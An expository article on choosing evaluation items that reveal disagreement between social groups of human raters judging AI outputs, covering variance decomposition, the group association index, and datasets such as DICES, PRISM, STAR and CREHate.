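# Selecting test items likely to expose group disagreement about AI outputs

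## Group disagreement and why randomly chosen items rarely show it

Developers of AI systems test them partly by asking people, called raters or annotators, to judge outputs, for example whether an answer is safe or a comment is offensive. They usually collect several judgments of each output and keep only the majority verdict. Discarding the other judgments does little harm when there is a right answer and the mistakes are random, but it does more when people from different social groups sincerely disagree about an output. The groups agree on most outputs, so a tester who picks outputs at random finds only a few cases where they disagree. Test builders therefore often use targeting, which means any selection that makes those cases more likely to enter the test set.

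One example comes from DICES-350, a public collection of 350 conversations between people and a chatbot, each judged for safety by 123 raters. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which is close to medical advice. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that college-educated raters judged the reply unsafe, while raters with a high-school education or less judged it safe.

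The conversation is an *item*, one thing that raters judge. An item can be a prompt, an AI output, or a prompt with one or more outputs. The raters are sorted into *groups* by education. The comparison was possible only because DICES includes *disaggregated labels*, which record each rater's judgment along with the rater's group. A single merged verdict would not have shown the difference.

An item's *group gap* is the difference between two groups' true rates of giving a certain judgment. A group's true rate is the rate a tester would find if every member rated the item with care. With only a few raters per group, an apparent gap can arise by luck. An item with a large group gap is *contested*. Many items divide raters but not groups, because half of each group says yes and half says no. These items are only *split*, and much of what follows depends on this distinction.

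### What a random test set shows

A tester normally starts with an *item pool*, all the candidate items, and hopes that it resembles the *target population of items*, those that the eventual claim is about, such as everyday chatbot traffic. Suppose that on 5% of the pool, most of the larger group says "safe" while most of the smaller group says "unsafe", and that the two groups reach the same verdict on the other 95%. A system that always follows the larger group will match the smaller group's verdict on about 95% of randomly drawn items. That looks like a good score for serving the smaller group, but the system gives the opposite verdict to that group's every time the two groups disagree.

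Because only 5% of items are contested, random selection also makes systems hard to tell apart. A second system that sides with the smaller group on half of the contested items would score 97.5%. The two systems would differ on about five of 200 random items, compared with 100 of 200 contested items. A test of only 20 random items has a 36% chance (0.95 to the twentieth power) of including no contested items.

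The 5% is an assumption for the arithmetic, and the real share depends on the items, the question and the groups. Some evidence suggests that it can be low even in material meant to provoke. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) measured polarization, meaning a second peak in the distribution of ratings on an item. Their measure runs from 0, when ratings gather around one point, to 1, when two peaks are equally high. Most DICES items were unpolarized on the questions about racism, although the people who produced the conversations had been trying to provoke the chatbot. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest that the chatbot's training had steered it away from the worst replies. By contrast, they found many polarized items in two collections of human-written text. Polarization is not the same as a group gap, so these results give only a rough idea of how common contested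 items are.

A classifier's overall accuracy can similarly hide how much worse it does on items that raters dispute. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained a standard text classifier on HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts in which three raters labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The classifier matched the majority label on 80% of the posts where the raters agreed and 58% of those where they disagreed, for an overall accuracy of 69%. Roughly half of the posts in that dataset were disputed. If only one in twenty had been, the same two rates would have given an overall accuracy of 79%, one point below the score on undisputed posts.

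### Carelessness, individuals and groups

Raters may disagree because some were careless or confused, because individuals differ, or because groups differ. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) distinguish noise, which comes from inattention, unclear guidelines and plain error, from signal, which arises when raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience to answer. They advise fixing the task to reduce noise while preserving the signal. They add that even the most subjective task contains some noise, so a tester cannot assume that every stray rating reflects a point of view.

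Some raters in DICES were clearly confused about the task. The instructions asked them to judge the chatbot's reply, but Oesterling and colleagues found that some marked a conversation unsafe whenever the *user* had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had answered safely. Other disagreements were harder to classify. Some raters thought it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject instead of objecting, and the guidelines did not settle the point. Oesterling and colleagues call this policy ambiguity, and they concede that it is not fully separate from a difference in values, since anyone who clarifies the rule has to take a side.

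HateXplain offers one way to test whether raters disagree because they are confused or because they hold different views, since its raters also highlighted the words that led them to their label. If disagreement came from misreading, raters who disagreed should have highlighted different words. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts where raters were divided between "hate speech" and "offensive". In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, the highlighted words overlapped substantially (a shared fraction of at least 0.3), and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These results fit different thresholds for hate better than they fit inattention. The data can't show whether the thresholds belong to groups or to individuals, because HateXplain has only three raters per post and no record of who they are.

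Individual differences are easy to underrate. Two women of the same age, education and religion can disagree about a joke, and dividing the raters by any of these traits won't explain why. One group may also misread the instructions more often than another, and the resulting difference in rates looks just like a difference in values. A measured gap is therefore a reason to check the item and the wording of the task before drawing conclusions about what a group believes.

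### Splitting the variance of one item

Disagreement in yes/no ratings can be split exactly into disagreement between groups and disagreement within them. If "yes, flag this" is coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance of the ratings is p(1 − p), where p is the share of all raters who flag the item. This variance is a natural measure of *overall disagreement*, meaning how much raters differ when their groups are ignored. It is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when exactly half flag the item.

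Now let groups A and B make up shares a and b of the raters, with a + b = 1, and let pA and pB be their rates of flagging. Then p = a·pA + b·pB, and

p(1 − p) = [a·pA(1 − pA) + b·pB(1 − pB)] + ab(pA − pB)²

The bracket is the average variance within the groups, weighted by their size. The last term is the between-group part. Subtracting the bracket from p(1 − p) leaves a·pA² + b·pB² − p², and substituting for p turns that into ab(pA − pB)², which confirms the identity.

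In a hypothetical rater pool, group B is a 20% minority. Both groups flag item X at a rate of 50% and item Y at 16%. The majority flags item Z at 5%, and the minority flags it at 60%.

| Item | Majority flags | Minority flags | All raters flag | Within groups | Between groups | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Y | 16% | 16% | 16% | 0.134 | 0 | 0.134 |
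| Z | 5% | 60% | 16% | 0.086 | 0.048 | 0.134 |

X has by far the largest total variance but no group gap. Z has a gap of 55 percentage points, but its total variance is little more than half that of X. Y and Z have identical totals because total variance depends only on p, the overall rate, however differently the groups contribute to it. A tester who keeps the items with the most overall disagreement will keep X and may well drop Z, the only one of the three on which the minority's view differs from the majority's.

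The factor ab makes this a problem for minorities in particular. With a 20% minority, ab is 0.16, so even if every member of the minority says yes to an item and every member of the majority says no, the total variance is only 0.16 and the item still ranks below X. With a 5% minority, the total variance of such an item is only 0.0475. Recruiting equal numbers from both groups helps. With a = b = 0.5, the rates of item Z give a total variance of 0.219, which is much closer to that of X but still lower.

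Careless rating can increase overall disagreement while reducing the information that ratings provide about groups. Suppose one rating in ten is a coin toss. The majority's observed rate on Z rises to 9.5%, and the minority's falls slightly to 59%. Total variance rises from 0.134 to 0.156, while the between-group part falls from 0.048 to 0.039.

Ranking items by variance is nonetheless done in practice, and it is sensible for some purposes. *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025) treats high variance in the scores for a pairing of nationality and attribute as a proxy for sociocultural contention. It finds that negative traits are almost three times as common in the 20% of pairings with high variance as in the rest. This helps identify topics that divide people, but it doesn't show whether they divide along social lines, since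 pairings like X and pairings with a true group gap can both have high variance.

Overall disagreement and group differences are also only loosely related across whole datasets. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares several datasets using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.27 for a large set of toxicity ratings and 0.24 for the DICES safety ratings, so raters disagreed about equally in both. Yet demographic characteristics predicted the toxicity ratings strongly and the safety ratings weakly.

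### The group association index

A widely applicable way to look for group differences across a whole dataset comes from Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, a framework for measuring how far raters' judgments go together with their group membership. Its central quantity is the *group association index*:

group association index = agreement among members of the group ÷ agreement between members and everyone else

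The framework leaves the choice of agreement statistic open. In their main results, Prabhakaran and colleagues calculate the index by dividing Krippendorff's alpha within a group by a related statistic that compares only pairs of raters from different groups. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders about as much as with one another. A higher index means they agree more among themselves, while a lower one means they agree more with outsiders, which suggests that the group label covers people who have little in common on this task.

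Dividing one agreement figure by the other helps account for task difficulty. Members of a group may agree with each other only because the task is easy and everybody agrees, or disagree with outsiders only because it is hard and nobody agrees. In both cases, the two figures move together and the index stays near 1. To check whether a value could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test. They shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times, recompute the index each time, and see how often a random group produces a value as extreme as the real one.

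On DICES-350, with 19 unreliable raters removed, neither age nor gender alone had a significant effect. Latine raters had an index of 1.14, the ratio of their agreement with each other (0.215) to their agreement with other raters (0.189). The larger effects appeared in combinations of race and gender, which an analysis by gender alone would have missed. White men had an index of 1.26, which Prabhakaran and colleagues trace to a strong tendency to answer "safe" (by nearly three to one), and Asian women had an index of 0.54.

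For choosing items the index has a serious limitation: it describes a dataset, and one number for a dataset does not reveal which items produced it. It also dilutes rare gaps. Take 100 items and a great many raters, and let both groups flag 70 of the items at 10% and 25 of them at 90%. The remaining five have the rates of item Z. Agreement comes to about 0.56 within the minority and 0.53 across the groups, for an index of 1.04. In DICES-350 the index for millennials was 1.05, and the permutation test did not distinguish it from chance. A dataset can thus contain several sharply contested items and still look unremarkable. (The mix of items also affects the agreement statistics themselves.)

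High index values also need careful interpretation. The second dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues analyzed contains social media comments rated for offensiveness in 21 countries. Its highest index was 2.23, for raters over 50 in the Chinese cultural sphere. Their agreement with one another was only 0.137, but the ratio was large because their agreement with everyone else was close to zero (0.061). So the index does not measure how united a group is, how much it differs from others on any item, or in which direction. Prabhakaran and colleagues add that it cannot separate disagreement worth preserving from disagreement that better training would remove.

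### Demographic groups as a proxy

A standing objection to this approach, supported by considerable evidence, is that age, sex and ethnicity are crude stand-ins for the experience and values that shape a judgment. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, fitted statistical models to four datasets of harmful language, accounting separately for each rater's and each item's general tendency. In two of the four, no rater characteristic had a reliable effect of its own. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports mostly weak associations between raters' politics and their labels for election-related posts. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.06 or 0.07 for conspiracy labels and reached 0.27 only for ideology and the label "speculation". *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against the ecological fallacy of inferring an individual's judgment from a group average.

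However, most of these results concern averages over many items, which can hide the disagreement a tester is looking for. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos illustrate this with a simulation of two comments about which men and women disagree in opposite directions. The difference disappears when the ratings are pooled. Maurer and colleagues themselves found that effects often appeared only when a rater characteristic met a particular kind of text. For instance, women may rate comments with slurs about prostitution as more toxic than men do, but agree with men about other comments. A group gap describes rates on one item, so the ecological fallacy arises only if someone uses the gap to predict how an individual member of the group would rate it.

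This reply seems right, but it does not show that demographic groups are the best ones to use. Neither the variance formula nor the group association index requires them. A tester could just as well group raters by their answers to a values questionnaire, and there is some reason to try. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the raters of one large dataset into two halves and analyzed each separately. The only characteristic with an independent effect in both halves was the weight a rater gave to protecting vulnerable people from harm.

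## Asking people to write provocative or controversial prompts

Testers can collect items that groups might disagree on by asking people to write prompts and then showing the system's answers to raters. They give the writers one of two instructions. In *adversarial probing*, often called red teaming, writers try to make the system produce something unsafe. In *controversy guidance*, they raise something that people in their community disagree about.

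Asking for adversarial prompts and asking for controversial ones both bring in provocative material, but they select for different things. Suppose an adversarial writer asks a chatbot how to build a weapon. If the chatbot explains, nearly every rater in every group will flag the answer, and if it refuses, almost nobody will. The gap between groups is close to zero in both cases. The writer may happen to write a prompt that produces a contested answer, such as a joke that only some people find demeaning, but the adversarial instruction doesn't ask for one.

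A writer told to produce controversial prompts might ask a chatbot whether abortion should be legal. Groups may disagree about whether the answer is fair, even if it contains no failure. But if the chatbot politely summarizes both sides, people who disagree about abortion may agree that the answer is acceptable. A controversial prompt can therefore fail to produce an item that exposes disagreement, because the item also includes the chatbot's answer, which the writer doesn't control.

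### DICES: conversations written to provoke

People created the conversations used in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) by chatting with a chatbot for up to five turns and trying to provoke an undesirable or unsafe reply. Aroyo and colleagues drew two samples from the resulting corpus of about 8,000 conversations.

For DICES-990, Aroyo and colleagues sampled conversations from each of three levels of adversariality. They recruited 173 raters in the United States and India, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. For DICES-350, they drew half of the conversations from those that earlier raters had labeled safe and half from those labeled unsafe. They had 123 raters in the United States judge all 350 conversations. They then removed unreliable raters, such as those who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label, which left 104 raters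 and 36,400 overall judgments.

The rater pool is well suited to studying gaps between groups because every group judged the same items and none is so small that the others' ratings would obscure its own. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve combinations of age and ethnicity, and the retained pool had 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters.

The choice of conversations is less suited to exposing group disagreement, because neither DICES sample was stratified by disagreement. The quotas for DICES-350 could be filled with conversations that everyone calls safe or everyone calls unsafe. Many of the attempts at provocation also had little effect. Experts rated over 40% of the conversations benign (mostly banter) and divided the rest about evenly among debatable, moderate and extreme.

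The benign share is somewhat uncertain. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) count 153 benign conversations among the 656 that experts rated across both samples, or 23%. If at least 140 of the benign conversations came from DICES-350, at most about 4% of the rated conversations from DICES-990 were benign. That would be odd, since Aroyo and colleagues describe DICES-350 as the more clearly adversarial sample.

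Expert labels are also a poor guide to what ordinary raters will think. In DICES-350, the expert verdict differed from the raters' majority verdict on 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. A tester who balances a sample by expert verdict may therefore get a quite different balance of verdicts from the raters.

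### Group effects in DICES

Adversarial probing produced some conversations that raters seem to disagree about. Homan and colleagues describe one in which the user alludes to lynching and the chatbot replies cheerfully, apparently without understanding the allusion. Seventy percent of Black raters judged the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters.

Even with 104 raters, that gap of 34 percentage points is imprecise because it compares 25 White raters with 23 Black raters. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 7 to 61 points. Homan and colleagues also picked the conversation as an illustration, and a striking example is more likely than an ordinary one to be partly due to chance. If two groups had identical true rates on all 350 conversations, a standard test at the 5% level would still be expected to produce a significant difference on about 17 of them.

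Although this conversation was chosen because White and Black raters differed on it, most of the disagreement was within each group. With equal shares of White and Black raters, the variance formula from the previous section gives a total variance of 0.249, of which 0.029 (12%) is between the groups.

Homan and colleagues looked for group effects across all 1,340 conversations using Bayesian multilevel models, which are regressions that account for how ratings by the same person, or of the same conversation, tend to be similar. Without this adjustment, a few strict raters could make their whole group look strict. Ethnicity and gender had strong joint effects, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women, which fits the group association index results described earlier.

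They also found something more useful for choosing items: raters of every ethnicity responded to how harmful a conversation was, but Indigenous and South Asian raters were particularly sensitive to it. If that is right, the size of a group gap depends partly on how severe the content is, which a tester can control. The finding about Indigenous raters is tentative because there were only ten of them.

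Raters within the same group often disagree, and how groups rank on internal agreement depends on the statistic. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine raters agreed with each other most by a measure of inter-rater reliability, but White raters agreed most by the share of a group choosing its most popular answer. This is probably because reliability statistics correct for chance, so agreement counts for little when a group answers "safe" most of the time. Even Latine raters agreed only weakly, as the earlier figures showed.

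### What adversarial writers aim for

Rewards can steer people who write adversarial prompts away from contested items. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest of this kind. Participants typed prompts that looked harmless, saw up to 12 pictures from several image generators, and submitted any picture they considered unsafe. Five professional raters, from a pool of 14, then checked each submission.

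A submission earned 0.2 points for each rater who judged the prompt safe and the image unsafe. An image that all five condemned could therefore earn a full point, while one that divided them three to two could earn at most 0.6. Quaye and colleagues gave partial credit so that disagreement among raters would not penalize writers too heavily. The scheme still paid best for images that everyone condemned. (A multiplier for creativity rewarded variety, but variety is a different thing from division.)

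Participants and raters both labeled the type of harm, and their totals differ greatly by type:

| Type of harm | Images participants labeled | At least 1 of 5 raters | At least 2 raters | At least 3 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 792 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 267 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 22 | 3 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 119 | 14 | 4 |

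The labels in a row may refer to different images. Participants and raters reported similar numbers of sexual images, whereas a majority of raters applied the stereotype label to only three images in the whole collection. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds and experience shape what they see as a stereotype.

That is plausible, and it makes the stereotype images a good place to look for contested items. But it is not yet evidence of a group gap, because the contest did not collect participants' demographics, the professional raters were probably less diverse than the participants, and participants, unlike the raters, had a reason to report harms. The DIVE dataset later drew its items from this collection, using a further selection step discussed under pilot rounds.

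The choice of subject also matters. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave each adversarial writer a generated set of instructions that specified a rule to get the chatbot to break, a kind of use to imitate and how forcefully to push. When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also specified a demographic group to target. The study collected 8,360 dialogues from 225 writers.

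Weidinger and colleagues compared the STAR dialogues with two collections made under more open instructions, one by the AI company Anthropic and one at DEF CON, a hacker convention. They sampled up to 4,000 dialogues from each source and sorted them into clusters by meaning. A cluster about gender and racial bias contained 25% of the STAR dialogues, 4% of Anthropic's and 1% of DEF CON's. Anthropic's writers concentrated on crime, malicious requests and explicit stories, while common themes at DEF CON included passwords and personal data.

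The STAR instructions named hate and stereotypes, so writers predictably wrote about them. The other two collections are more informative because they show which subjects writers choose on their own. Many of those subjects, such as help with crime or stolen passwords, seem unlikely to divide social groups. A tester who wants contested items from adversarial probing should therefore assign the subject.

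### PRISM: asking for controversy

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, and asked each to hold six conversations with language models. Two were controversy-guided, and participants were to raise something controversial "or where people would disagree in your community, culture or country". For comparison, two were unguided, so participants could talk about anything, and two were values-guided, on something important to the participant or representative of their values.

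Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations.

The instructions clearly affected what people wrote about. Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening prompts by meaning, which placed 70% of them in 22 topics. Conversations in which people were asked to discuss something controversial were more often about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, the Israel–Palestine conflict and abortion. Those in which people were asked to discuss their values were more often about relationships, job searches and religion, and unguided conversations were more often about popular culture, recipes and travel. Climate change was the only topic with no significant link to the type of conversation.

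Participants' personal characteristics were also linked to the topics they raised, though less consistently. After accounting for the type of conversation, 11% of the estimated links between a personal characteristic and a topic were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and participants from the United States asked about abortion more often than those from any other region.

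Even so, people of different backgrounds often asked much the same thing, so asking for controversial prompts does not simply lead each group to write about its own concerns. Kirk and colleagues examined small clusters of closely similar prompts and found that 84% of the clusters had a mix of participants at least as varied as random sampling would produce. One cluster of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

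PRISM cannot be used to measure a group gap on any single item. Participants rated answers to prompts they had written themselves, so each item has only one rater, and estimating a group's rate on an item requires many. Comparing group averages doesn't solve this problem. If older people ask about elections and younger people ask about something else, a difference in their ratings may reflect the questions, the models' skill at answering them, or the raters' standards. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this confounding when they compare the models that different groups prefer.

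The clusters of similar prompts only partly help. Kirk and colleagues found that people still rated differently within them, but those people had not seen the same answers. If four models are drawn at random from 21, two participants will have fewer than one model in common on average (4 × 4/21, or about 0.8). Even the same model can word its answer differently for each participant.

### How a shared panel would repair this

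A tester could turn PRISM into a set of comparable items by collecting new ratings. The tester would draw, say, 100 opening prompts from each of the three conditions, keep one recorded answer to each, and show all 300 prompt-answer pairs to one panel. With 50 raters from each of two groups, the panel would give 30,000 judgments, fewer than the retained DICES-350 raters gave. The panel should exclude the people who wrote the prompts, since they know what answers they hoped to get.

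Each item would then have an estimated group gap, with a 95% margin of error of up to about 20 percentage points. If controversy guidance works, contested items should be more common among the controversy-guided prompts than among the unguided ones. PRISM's topic analysis makes that likely but doesn't establish it, because an answer on a divisive topic can still satisfy everyone, or no one. Kirk and colleagues found that refusals lowered ratings, so some answers to controversial questions may have annoyed all sides equally.

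The panel should answer a concrete question, such as whether the reply takes a side. PRISM's slider works for measuring one person's preferences, but Kirk and colleagues concede that two people can mean different things by the same position on it. The results would apply only to prompts like those PRISM's participants wrote, because there is no list of all the prompts people might have written.

### Does it matter who writes the prompts?

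Members of a group may know better than outsiders which remarks hurt. STAR, by Weidinger and colleagues, tested a version of this idea by assigning half of the attacks on each demographic group to writers from that group and half to other writers. Writers from the targeted group got the chatbot to break some rule in 41% of dialogues, compared with 35% for the others. They got it to break the specific rule they were assigned in 26% of dialogues, compared with 29% for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

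The raters' identity had a clearer effect. On dialogues about hate speech and stereotypes, raters from the targeted group found a violation in 45% of cases and other raters in 39%. (The second figure is 30% in the paper's running text, but 38% or 39% in its tables.) Hate speech accounted for most of the difference. Only 17% of dialogues had raters of both kinds, so the comparison does not directly measure how differently the two groups rate the same dialogues.

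The average also hides differences that run in opposite directions. When Weidinger and colleagues read samples of the raters' reasoning, members of the targeted group seemed quicker to object to indirect allusions and "positive" stereotypes. Other raters seemed quicker to object when the chatbot didn't push back on a user's offensive statement. These impressions come from reading examples, not from a count, but they suggest that writers looking for contested items might do better with allusions and "positive" stereotypes than with open abuse.

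STAR does not show whether members of a group write more contested prompts, because it compared how often writers succeeded. Two writers could succeed equally often even if one got the model to produce slurs that everyone condemns and the other got remarks that only the targeted group recognizes as insulting.

The Aya red-teaming data, from *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian et al., 2024), come closer to this distinction. Paid native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 harmful prompts and labeled each harm as global or local. People everywhere recognize a global harm, while recognizing a local one takes some knowledge of a culture or its history. One Filipino example concerns the schooling of the Badjao, an indigenous people whom the education system has neglected.

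Writers labeled 34% of their prompts local, and the share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. French and English had the next-highest shares, 45% and 42%, so "local" does not mean "non-Western". Some of the variation may come from how the writers understood the definition.

Groups may rate an item differently when it involves a local harm, because outsiders may not notice the harm. The different ratings could then reflect knowledge more than values. A tester can check by showing the item to some raters with a one-line explanation of the harm and to others without it. If the explanation changes outsiders' minds, the groups did not disagree about what is acceptable.

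*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes PLACES, the largest recent effort to change who writes the prompts. Students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab submitted 26,139 image failures through an interface modeled on Adversarial Nibbler's. Only 83 of their prompts also appear in the Nibbler data. Stereotypes and bias were the most common type of harm in PLACES and sexual images were rare, whereas more than half of the images in Nibbler's first round had a sexual label.

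Some of the reported harms would probably be missed by most raters from other places. Participants in Ghana objected to a picture of a man waving with his left hand, and a participant in Karnataka objected to a picture of a monitor lizard inside a house, a bad omen in local belief. A writer without this local knowledge would have had no reason to submit either picture.

The two projects differed in too many other ways to attribute these findings to the writers' origins. The PLACES students attended workshops on AI safety, received regular feedback that encouraged them to draw on local life, and worked under faculty supervision for pay or other rewards. Nibbler's participants competed on a public leaderboard, and one of them submitted about 37% of the images in its first round. The projects also used different sets of image generators.

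Rastogi and colleagues found culturally specific terms in 74% of the Nibbler prompts but only 58% of the PLACES prompts, so local writers did not include cultural references in a larger share of prompts. They did add breadth, covering food, places, rituals and social life more fully in PLACES, while Nibbler's references leaned heavily towards art.

PLACES also lacks the ratings that would reveal a group gap. Faculty at the same universities checked the submissions, so the data show what local people reported but not whether others would disagree. To test whether authorship matters, researchers would need to give writers from two communities the same training, pay, models and instructions, then show all the items to one panel drawn from both. If writers from one community produced more items with large gaps between the two groups' ratings, researchers could attribute the difference to those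 writers' knowledge rather than to the workshop or the reward.

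## Choosing content tied to a culture or a social group

Testers can also look for contested items in material tied to a particular culture or social group, such as comments about gay people, posts full of local slang or questions about religious customs. Groups tend to judge such material differently when the judgment depends on knowledge, norms or exposure to harm that members of one group usually have and others usually lack. The knowledge might be what a slang word means, and the norm might be the objection in Ghana to waving with the left hand. People who have often been the target of a joke may hear a threat in it that others miss. Merely mentioning a group is not enough to cause disagreement. For example, hardly anyone would object to a chatbot reply that says a singer is Korean.

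### Different values or different knowledge

Two groups can understand an item equally well and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) asked three pools of American raters to judge the toxicity of 25,500 comments from news sites. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither. One comment called homosexuality a deviation from normal human behavior. All five LGBTQ raters who saw it judged it toxic, and none of the five control raters did. The wording is plain, so the two pools probably differed over what people may say about others.

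In other cases, one group doesn't know what the item means. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) presents CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts that people in five countries labeled as hate speech or not. One Australian post contained a slur for Aboriginal people. Most raters in Australia, Britain and South Africa called the post hate speech, while most in Singapore and the United States did not. The American raters might well have agreed with the Australians if they had known the word.

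If raters disagree because their values differ, someone then has to decide whose view the AI system should follow, or whether it should behave differently for different users. The raters who understand the item are better placed to judge it when the disagreement comes only from differences in knowledge.

An "unsure" option gives a first indication of which kind of gap a tester has found. Lee and colleagues let raters answer "I don't know", and the share of such answers depended on where the post came from:

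| Posts from | Australian raters | British raters | Singaporean raters | US raters | South African raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5% | 7% | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Britain | 6% | 5% | 4% | 1% | 7% |
| Singapore | 9% | 10% | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| South Africa | 14% | 13% | 8% | 3% | 4% |

Australian and British raters were about three times as likely as South Africans to answer "I don't know" about a South African post. Raters were probably unsure more often than they admitted, because the instructions urged them to choose a definite answer and warned that repeated "I don't know" answers could cost them their payment. Lee and colleagues suspect that the American raters, all highly experienced crowdworkers, avoided the option. They also collected five definite answers per post from every country, so the final country labels don't reflect the uncertainty.

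The option also misses people who don't realize they have misunderstood. A rater who has never seen a slur before may take it for a nickname and confidently answer "not hate". To catch this mistake, the tester can ask raters what the word refers to before they judge the post, then compare the gap between groups among all raters with the gap among those who answered correctly.

Suppose 90% of the people a slur targets (insiders) know the word, but only 25% of outsiders do. Among people who know it, 65% of insiders and 60% of outsiders flag a post containing it. Among people who don't, 10% of each group flag the post. Overall, about 60% of insiders and 23% of outsiders flag it, a gap of 37 percentage points. Among those who know the word, the gap is only 5 points, so most of the overall gap came from the difference in how many people in each group know the word.

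This comparison can overstate the role of knowledge, because outsiders who know the slur may have friends in the group and share its views. Giving the explanation to a random half of the raters, as suggested earlier for the local harms in the Aya data, avoids that problem. The explanation has to be neutral, because describing the word as an insult would give raters the answer.

Testers can also ask raters for their reasons. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analyzed 5,372 comments that raters wrote while judging 1,000 AI-generated images from the Adversarial Nibbler collection. One image came from a prompt about red paint over a sleeping man. Some raters described a man covered in blood, while others pointed out that the prompt said paint and that people who hadn't read it would see blood. These raters disagreed about what the picture showed, which is a matter of information.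 Comments don't represent all raters equally, since a third of the 637 raters wrote none and 14% wrote more than 20 each.

Raters in the same study generally judged the images more harmful to others than to themselves. If raters are asked only whether an image is "harmful", some may answer on behalf of a group they don't belong to, which could make a real gap between groups look smaller. Asking "How harmful do you find this?" as a separate question, as Wang and colleagues did, keeps the two judgments apart.

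### Ways of finding the items

Searching for mentions of a social group is the easiest method to automate. Goyal and colleagues used existing labels and classifiers to find 8,500 comments that mentioned African Americans and 8,500 that mentioned LGBTQ people, and added 8,500 that mentioned neither. Such a search misses harm that doesn't name its target, like the allusion to lynching in DICES. It can also bring stereotypes into the test set. If most comments that mention Black people in a news archive are about crime, a test set drawn from them will be mostly about crime too.

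Items with moral or religious themes may also expose disagreement. *D3CODE* (2024) is a dataset of offensiveness ratings from 21 countries. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) explain how they selected the dataset's 4,554 social media comments. They took 40% from comments mentioning groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. Another 10% expressed moral sentiments, which they identified with a classifier trained on labeled examples of moral language. Such a classifier is likely to miss moral judgments phrased differently from its training examples. Testers introduce stereotypes when they decide in advance which themes matter to whom, for instance by collecting religious items for one region and political items for another.

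Davani and colleagues did find support for looking at moral themes. Their 4,309 participants also completed a questionnaire about six moral concerns. Perceptions of offensiveness differed between world regions even after adjustment for gender, age and socioeconomic status, and differences in moral concerns, especially care for others and purity, accounted for part of this. Participants' moral values mattered far more than their region, which supports the earlier suggestion of grouping raters by their values.

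Test builders need local people to help them find a country's slang and events. For CREHate, Lee and colleagues recruited people who had spent most of their lives in Australia, Britain, Singapore or South Africa. The recruits listed commonly targeted groups in their country and the hateful words used for them, giving at least 20 keywords per country. The researchers then searched Reddit and the comments on YouTube news channels. They found posts on subjects that an American test builder would be unlikely to think of, such as the repeal of Singapore's law against gay sex. But a list of slurs represents each country by its prejudices and misses local subjects unrelated to abuse.

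Community members can instead write the items themselves, like the students in PLACES, who reported harms that no keyword would have found. But they may overlook what is too familiar to them, and a university student may know little about how older or rural people live. Writers asked to represent their culture may also supply the customs they think outsiders expect, or repeat stereotypes about a neighboring group. Other community members could check whether an item is typical before it enters the test set, although this might also remove the concerns of a minority within the community.

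### How much more disagreement this content brings

Goyal and colleagues report an apparently strong association between mentions of identity in a comment and disagreement between rater pools. The average toxicity ratings of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of the comments, and the LGBTQ and control pools differed that much on almost the same share. Of these high-disagreement comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' averages were equal.

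But two-thirds of the comments were chosen because they mentioned one of the two groups, so 71% is only slightly higher than expected. If the two counts define a mention in the same way, about 13% of the comments that mention an identity produced high disagreement, compared with 11% of the rest. Selecting comments on this basis alone would therefore help a tester very little.

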